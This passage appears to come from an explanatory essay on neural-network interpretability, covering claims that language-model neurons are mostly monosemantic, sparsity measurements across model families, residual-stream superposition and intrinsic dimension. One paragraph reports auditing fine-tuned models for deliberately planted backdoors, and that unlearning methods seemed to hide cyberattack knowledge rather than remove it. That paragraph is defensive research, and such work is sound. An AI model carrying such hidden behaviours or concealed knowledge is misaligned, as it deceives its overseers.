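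The second is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image network InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover, and they used the circuit to introduce the idea of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

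InceptionV1's last layer was another reason for pessimism, because researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99 to 100 percent of the retrained network's last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Under the superposition account, a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated features into each neuron.

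The size experiment is the strongest of this evidence because the two accounts predict different outcomes. Reinterpreting a single neuron is less convincing, since people can find something in common between almost any two pictures once they know a neuron responds to both. Showing the neuron V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car could further test the V-shape explanation. Image classifiers may also need superposition less than language models do, because they have to distinguish only about a thousand categories.

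### An estimate of 90 percent

Many current language models use neurons with a gate. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With g = 4, the activation is 7.9 for u = 2 and −7.9 for u = −2. With g = −4, it is only −0.14 for u = 2.

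When a neuron's activation is negative, it pushes the residual stream opposite to its output vector. Positive and negative activations can therefore do different jobs, so Cammarata counts them as separate "poles" of the neuron. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

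Cammarata calls the growth of offshoots "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be before it is ignored. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold gives it more jobs. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97 percent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. The estimate also depends on the tool used. One tool listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.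 Cammarata treats the 90 percent as a rough indication. Comparing it with 1.7 percent also exaggerates the change, because the 2023 project used an older model and a different measure.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that, across several language models and datasets, even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept consistently responded to other concepts too. But each concept tended to produce activations within its own range, with little overlap between ranges. If that is right, a researcher who looks only at the strongest activations may find a single concept in a neuron that responds to several. Whether that neuron is polysemantic then depends on whether the network uses the weaker activations.

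Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has a commercial interest in the question. The essay recommends studying neurons with experiments "at agentic scale", which would suit a seller of research agents. *Thinking in Silico*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, features such an agent priced at $1,000 a month. But Goodfire has also published sparse autoencoders, which the essay makes look less necessary.

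Other researchers were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Hilton's figure doesn't directly conflict with Cammarata's, because a person could have a good label for 90 percent of a model's neurons and still not know how they work together to produce an answer.

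### Can a description predict a neuron?

In the companion paper, published in November 2026, Tigges and colleagues replace the rough audit with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

The selected experts have 4,096 neurons per layer in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. If the activations followed a bell curve, the strongest 7.8 percent would make up just 38 percent of the sum of their squares, and removing the others would discard most of the signal. So either the activations are much more uneven than that, or the weak ones have little effect on the model's predictions. The rise in loss is not negligible, though.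 Using the earlier scaling exponent to convert loss into compute, it corresponds to training the model with about 1.8 times less compute.

To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use it, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly for Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

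The paper also includes random-direction baselines. This control is important because automated methods can find plausible descriptions even for latents trained on random networks. If random directions also had only a few tidy modes, having few modes would not distinguish neurons from other directions.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.

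This test is fairly easy because random text rarely has anything to do with a neuron's topic. A description that is too broad can also score well, such as "the word stop" in Gao and colleagues' example. And even with 95 percent accuracy, most of the passages a judge flags can be false positives when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand and the judge errs 5 percent of the time in both directions, then among a million passages it would correctly flag 950 and falsely flag nearly 50,000.

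The second test is harder. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had simulated token by token from the description. The simulated values undid 73 percent of the damage that perfect simulation would have undone. For instance, if switching a neuron off raises the loss by 10 units and perfect simulation would undo 8 of them, the simulated values undo about 5.8. Unlike the first test, this one penalizes a description that gets the timing or strength of activations wrong, and it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions more.

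In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write texts intended to activate the neurons. Some of these texts activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron, although a text written to maximize one activation may be unlike the model's usual input.

### What neurons write

A neuron can respond to several unrelated inputs and still have a single effect on the model, so Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron responds to both John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John", but the name is easy to see in what the neuron writes to the residual stream. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation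 is negative, so one has to reverse the sign of its output vector to read it.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to turn output vectors into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here show how small changes to each entry of the residual stream affect the model's later output. The lens averages these tables over many token positions. Multiplying the average by a neuron's output vector gives an estimate of which words the neuron makes more likely. Some positions have very noisy slopes, which make the average less reliable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain this problem in *Circuits Updates* and describe an improved version of the lens.

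Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This result concerns one activation at a time, so a neuron could still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The result therefore doesn't show that 99 percent of neurons have only one meaning.

Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common objections to studying neurons. One is that a concept's representation can change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented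 concepts related to the fact.

Neurons have had mixed results in practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they promote, without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Latents had a similar weakness in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. For steering, adding a neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained methods.

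Researchers can also compare neurons before and after fine-tuning, because each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original. This is difficult with separately trained dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help an auditor find hidden behaviors, such as backdoors, that researchers had deliberately trained into models. They also examined models trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

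### A smaller share but a larger number

The figure of 92.2 percent comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on November 28, 2026, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), studied 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons for every token.

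In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
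| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on the definition. They are sparser by the standard of the sparse hypothesis, which is that a small share of units is active. But an overseer who wants to read everything a model computes cares about the number of active units. The largest Gemma 3 model has 286,000 active neurons per token, or an average of about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries for the same family with a target of 10 to 150 active latents per layer.

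That comparison favors the dictionaries too much, because they leave part of the activation vector unexplained and researchers usually test them one layer at a time. The full set of neurons reproduces an MLP block's output exactly but gives a very long list, while a dictionary gives a short list that reproduces it only approximately. The large numbers don't contradict Arora and colleagues' result, because predicting ordinary text involves far more than one choice between "is" and "are".

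The pseudonymous study also counts the neurons in Goodfire's test model differently. In addition to the experts that the router selects, this model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of its neurons. If the shared expert's 512 neurons per layer are included, the test kept 832 of 4,608 neurons, or 18 percent, instead of 7.8 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the permitted loss. By this measure, Goodfire's model is still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models, but less sparse than the 7.8 percent figure suggests.

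Routing could also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, all of that expert's neurons will seem to specialize in law because they rarely receive anything else. The group found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the explanation may not apply there. They also haven't tested whether neurons have one main job, but they plan to examine that next.

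### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if every neuron responded to exactly one feature, the neurons' output vectors would still overlap in the residual stream. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons, and all of them write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors per dimension, and at most 4,096 of the vectors can be at right angles to one another.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) says she expects superposition in the residual stream of well-trained models at or near full capacity, but not in their neurons. She reasons that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Networks could compensate with some form of error correction, but she thinks its drawbacks would probably outweigh its benefits.

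A gated neuron can help limit interference. If slight overlaps between directions in the stream produce a weak false signal, a neuron with a nearly shut gate passes almost none of it on. This works less well when unrelated features share neurons. When one feature activates a shared neuron, the neuron also writes part of the other feature to the stream, adding noise that later layers must handle.

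Linsefors also cites a result from VPD, a method from Goodfire that divides a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components in MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons held features in superposition. This is indirect evidence, because the method could have missed components or merged several into one. Still, superposition in neurons is possible, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got 50 neurons to share 100 features by changing the loss in the toy networks discussed earlier. Linsefors argues that language models would benefit little from it.

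Models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, which is a common argument for superposition in MLP blocks. Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts suggests another explanation. If a fact depends on a combination of neurons with related meanings, the same neurons can serve many facts. One layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, which form over 100 million possible pairs.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) still starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. The paper also describes a problem that would remain even if every unit were perfectly interpretable. The direct connection between an earlier unit and a later one is the dot product of the first unit's output vector with the second unit's input weights. Because all units communicate through the same narrow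 residual stream, many of these products are nonzero even when the units are unrelated.

Interpretable neurons would not be enough to make the connections between them interpretable. Llama 3 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in which one neuron is in an earlier layer than the other. A researcher who read the connections directly from the weights would find many that the model never uses or that slightly harm its predictions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that many pairs of connected features were never active together across millions of tokens.

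Interpretable neurons would also not provide a short description of the residual stream. Cognitive Revolution reports that Balsam expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model. He considers MLP blocks fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects the residual stream to need dictionaries built from subspaces, and attention to need a method that decomposes its weights. Most measurements of intrinsic dimension in language models concern the residual stream, so interpretable neurons wouldn't by themselves explain why those measurements are so low.

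## How do low measured dimensions fit with thousands of features?

A layer's activations can require a dictionary of 100,000 directions and still have an intrinsic dimension of 50, because the intrinsic dimension depends on how many features can vary around a given activation, not on the total number of features. This follows from the sparse formula alone.

### What a sparse code predicts

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 16,384 features, and each input activates 50 of them with strengths that vary freely. Activations that use the same 50 features are weighted sums of the same 50 directions, so they fill a flat, 50-dimensional piece of the space. Each other set of 50 features gives another piece, and the full set of activations is the union of these pieces. Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarize superposition as having far fewer active features than neurons (here, the layer's dimensions),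 far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. In this example the four numbers are 50, 4,096, 16,384 and about 10¹⁴⁶.

To get from one piece to another, at least one feature has to switch off. A point whose 50 active features all have strengths well above zero therefore has no other piece close by, so its local dimension is 50, even if the dictionary contains 16 million features.

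The linear dimension is much higher, because the pieces point in different directions and together span the whole space. If the features are independent and equally common and have random directions, the participation ratio is

1 / (1/4,096 + 1/16,384) ≈ 3,277.

So the intrinsic and linear dimensions can differ by a factor of 65 even though no piece of the cloud is curved.

A feature that is simply on or off adds nothing to the local dimension, because its strength can't change by a small amount. If 30 of the 50 active features are on or off, the local dimension is 20. A feature manifold adds its own dimension, which can be smaller than the dimension of the subspace that contains it. For example, the curve that represents the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku adds only one dimension, although it spans a six-dimensional subspace and two or three latents are active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues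 compare such latents to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in one small region of its surroundings. Many place cells can track an animal's position on a floor, but that position has only two dimensions.

We should therefore expect the intrinsic dimension to be lower than the number of active latents, so an estimate of 20 does not contradict a dictionary with an L0 of 80. Researchers also choose the 80 rather than measure it from the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between active latents and unexplained variance, with no kink to mark one number of latents as the right one.

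### What an estimator would return

If the active sets are random, no two of the 10,000 samples will have the same one, because there are 10¹⁴⁶ possible sets. Two random sets of 50 features share 0.15 features on average, and 86 percent of pairs share none. A sample typically shares only 3 features with its best match among the other 9,999. Every neighbour therefore lies on a different piece, so we can learn little about the dimension of any one piece from the distances between neighbours.

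One can still roughly calculate the dimension TwoNN would return. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared distance between two vectors is approximately the sum of the squared differences in their features' strengths. TwoNN's estimate is approximately the slope of log P(r) against log r at the distance of the nearest neighbours, where P(r) is the share of points within distance r. The following figures come from this calculation, which assumes that the squared distances are nearly normally distributed, and not from measurements or simulations.

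| How the features occur | True local dimension | Approximate TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random features, all with strength 1 | 0 | 260 |
| 50 random features, strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Each feature independently active, 50 on average, strengths from 0 to 1 | about 50 | 80 |
| 328 topics, each with its own 50 features that are always active together, strengths from 0 to 1 | 50 | 20 |

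The approximation is crude. It gives about 29 for the evenly filled 50-dimensional cube from Doimo's tests, where GRIDE gave 34. But the differences between the rows are much larger than this gap.

On-off features produce the highest estimate, although strictly they add no dimensions. This is because all the vectors then have nearly the same length and are nearly the same distance apart, so the ratio of neighbour distances is very close to 1. When the vectors vary in length, the short ones are closer to all the others, which spreads out the distances and lowers the estimate. In the last row, neighbours do lie on the same piece, but each topic has only about 30 samples, which is far too few to reveal 50 dimensions.

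The closest work to a simulation of on-off features comes from physics. In *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data*, Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio (2024) define a dimension for lists of zeros and ones. It equals the length of the list if the entries are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. They fit it to the number of entries that differ between pairs of lists, which avoids the shortage of near neighbours. With 2,500 samples of 10,000 weakly linked entries, they obtained a dimension of 8,047. Joining 100 such blocks gave 804,624, almost exactly 100 times as much. When the entries influenced one another so strongly that most had the same value, the dimension per entry fell towards zero.

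Acevedo and colleagues also applied this to whole passages in the language model Pythia-410M, keeping only the sign of each activation. In the last layer, the dimension per entry fell steadily as passages got longer, as expected if distant parts of a text are related. But these entries are coordinates of the activation vectors, not features, so the experiment shows that dependence lowers dimension but not which features depend on one another.

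### Do low estimates point to clusters?

The measured values for language models are mostly in the tens. They are lower than the values in all three rows of the table where features occur independently, and close to the value in the row with topics. The measurements therefore count against the simplest version of the sparse hypothesis, in which dozens of equally common features of similar strength occur independently.

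Words don't occur independently, as Prieto and colleagues showed with month names. They also point out that a few principal components often approximate the correlations in real data, including text, well. Latents show some of the same structure. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped latents that were active in the same stretches of text and found that the groups tended to occupy separate regions of activation space. But in an image model, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found that concepts were active together without forming clear clusters.

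Low estimates could also have causes other than clusters. A few very strong features could dominate the distances between vectors, and so could large differences in the vectors' lengths. Osman and colleagues found that repeated last words create clusters of their own. Uneven sampling also increased the bias of every estimator tested in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), especially for high-dimensional shapes.

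A shuffling experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could record the latents' strengths on 10,000 texts, shuffle each latent's values across the texts, and rebuild the vectors. This would preserve each latent's frequency and range of strengths but scramble which latents are active together. If the estimated dimension rose from 20 to 100, co-occurrence would explain most of the difference. If it barely changed, the strengths or frequencies would be the more likely explanation.

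Even if co-occurrence is the cause, the local dimension may be much higher than the estimate. In the example with topics, the features always appear together, but each feature's strength varies freely, so the local dimension is still 50. It would fall only if the strengths were also tied to one another.

### Comparing active latents with dimension

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves a direct link between intrinsic dimension and L0, the number of latents active at a time. Suppose activations near some point fill a smooth 20-dimensional patch, but the autoencoder can use only 10 latents at a time. Any one set of 10 latents covers at most 10 dimensions, so an accurate autoencoder has to use different sets for points that lie close together. This should be rare if the local dimension is in the tens, since typical dictionaries allow 80 or 160 active latents. It could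 become common if estimates of the local dimension are far too low.

Lubana and colleagues also measured how dimension changes along a text in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each token position, they estimated dimension as one divided by the average squared cosine similarity between vectors from different texts. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later tokens need more concepts, whereas standard autoencoders are designed as if the number were the same at every position.

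However, their measure is a participation ratio, which is a linear dimension. In the example with 16,384 independent features, the ratio would be about 3,277 whether 5 or 500 features were active at a time. The rise is good evidence that activations spread over more directions later in a text, but it doesn't show that a single token has more active features.

The prediction that more active features mean more local dimensions fits better with the results of *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023). The paper developed metrics that distinguish sparse sums from several other kinds of data. Language model activations fitted sparse sums significantly better than control data did, and they appeared to be sparsest in the first and last layers. Intrinsic dimension usually peaks between those layers, as predicted. The match is only approximate, because many models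 have a second, smaller peak in dimension near the last layer, and the two measurements come from different studies.

### An effective number of features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measure how many latents a layer uses overall, rather than how many are active at once, and give less weight to those it rarely uses. Each latent's share is its total strength over all samples divided by the total for all latents. The effective number of features, F, is e raised to the entropy of these shares, the same calculation that turns the shares of variance into an effective number of directions. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the layer's width, which is above 1 if the layer has more effective features than dimensions.

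To test the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions. The values obtained through sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the models' weights. In the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active for one MLP block, but the effective number was 5,600. A figure caption in the same paper gives 10,000 for the peak, or 20 times the width. Across layers, the effective number rose early and then fell, which they compare to the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension.

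The two measures count different things, even though their profiles are similar. If 1,000 latents have equal shares, F is 1,000 whether each input activates one of them or all of them. The local dimension could be 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. F is closer to a weighted dictionary size, and in the union of flat pieces, that size can be almost any number for a given intrinsic dimension.

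F also depends on the dictionary. In a test on a small network with a strong enough sparsity penalty, F levelled off as dictionaries grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising because features kept splitting. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count of features.

### Directions that change the output

Many directions in which activations vary may have little effect on the model's output. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) try to count only the directions that affect it substantially. They take the slopes of the output scores with respect to each entry of a layer's residual stream, multiply the table of slopes by its own transpose, and average over inputs. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix measure how strongly each direction affects the output. The layer's causal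 dimension is the effective number of these eigenvalues, calculated from their entropy.

Computing the full matrix takes a lot of compute, so its dimension was estimated indirectly from seven dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. As dictionary size grew from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, the number of latents that were active reasonably often rose by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a fixed threshold rose by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. Most of the additional latents therefore seem to have little effect on the output, at least individually.

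Sarkar and Deka extrapolated the second curve to dictionaries of unlimited size and got a causal dimension of about 1,990. This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 545 to 5,130, although the dimension can't exceed 2,304. The fit uses only the four largest dictionaries, and the count fell from 328 to 171 before rising. The method also counts latents, several of which can share one direction, and it recovered none of the 50 known causal directions in a test.

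The figure of 328 reflects only the choice of threshold, which was set so that 2 percent of the smallest dictionary's latents would pass. The same rule guarantees the same count for Gemma 2 9B. The finding that the number of causal latents grows more slowly than the number of active ones also depends on the threshold. In one check with a threshold ten times lower, the number of causal latents rose 21-fold, faster than the number of active ones.

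A causal dimension near 2,000 could be compatible with an intrinsic dimension of 20. The slopes measure how the output would respond if the activation vector were pushed in any direction, including directions in which real inputs never move it. They are also averaged over inputs, and the output may be sensitive to different directions for different inputs. To connect the two quantities, researchers would have to measure how much of the natural variation around a given point affects the output.

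### Low dimension without a sparse code

A low intrinsic dimension is close to neutral evidence on whether activations have a sparse, interpretable code, because dense variation along only a few directions gives a low dimension just as easily as sparse features do. It is evidence against some alternatives, such as activations that vary equally and independently along all 4,096 dimensions. In that case, the approximation used for the table gives a TwoNN estimate of nearly 400, far above the measured values.

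*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple model that is a good counterexample, because its activations can be low-dimensional without being sparse. Each activation vector has a fixed amount of one direction, plus independent, normally distributed amounts of several others at right angles to it. With 20 of these others, the intrinsic and linear dimensions are both 20, but every direction is active on every input. The variation is equally large along all 20 directions, so the cloud of activations looks the same after any rotation among them, and no choice of axes is more natural than another.

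A sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct this cloud exactly, using one latent for the fixed direction and two for each of the others, one for positive amounts and one for negative. Only 21 latents would be active at a time, which would look extremely sparse in a dictionary of 16,384. A low L0 and a low intrinsic dimension together therefore don't establish that a network has sparse features.

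Dense, low-dimensional codes may also occur in working networks. Bereska and colleagues examined small transformers that reverse or sort short lists. They found about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting, and when they compressed the layers to fewer dimensions than that, the networks began to fail instead of using superposition. They suggest this is probably because these tasks need much the same features on every input. Some of the networks were translated directly from human-readable programs, so their computations were understandable even though their features were not sparse.
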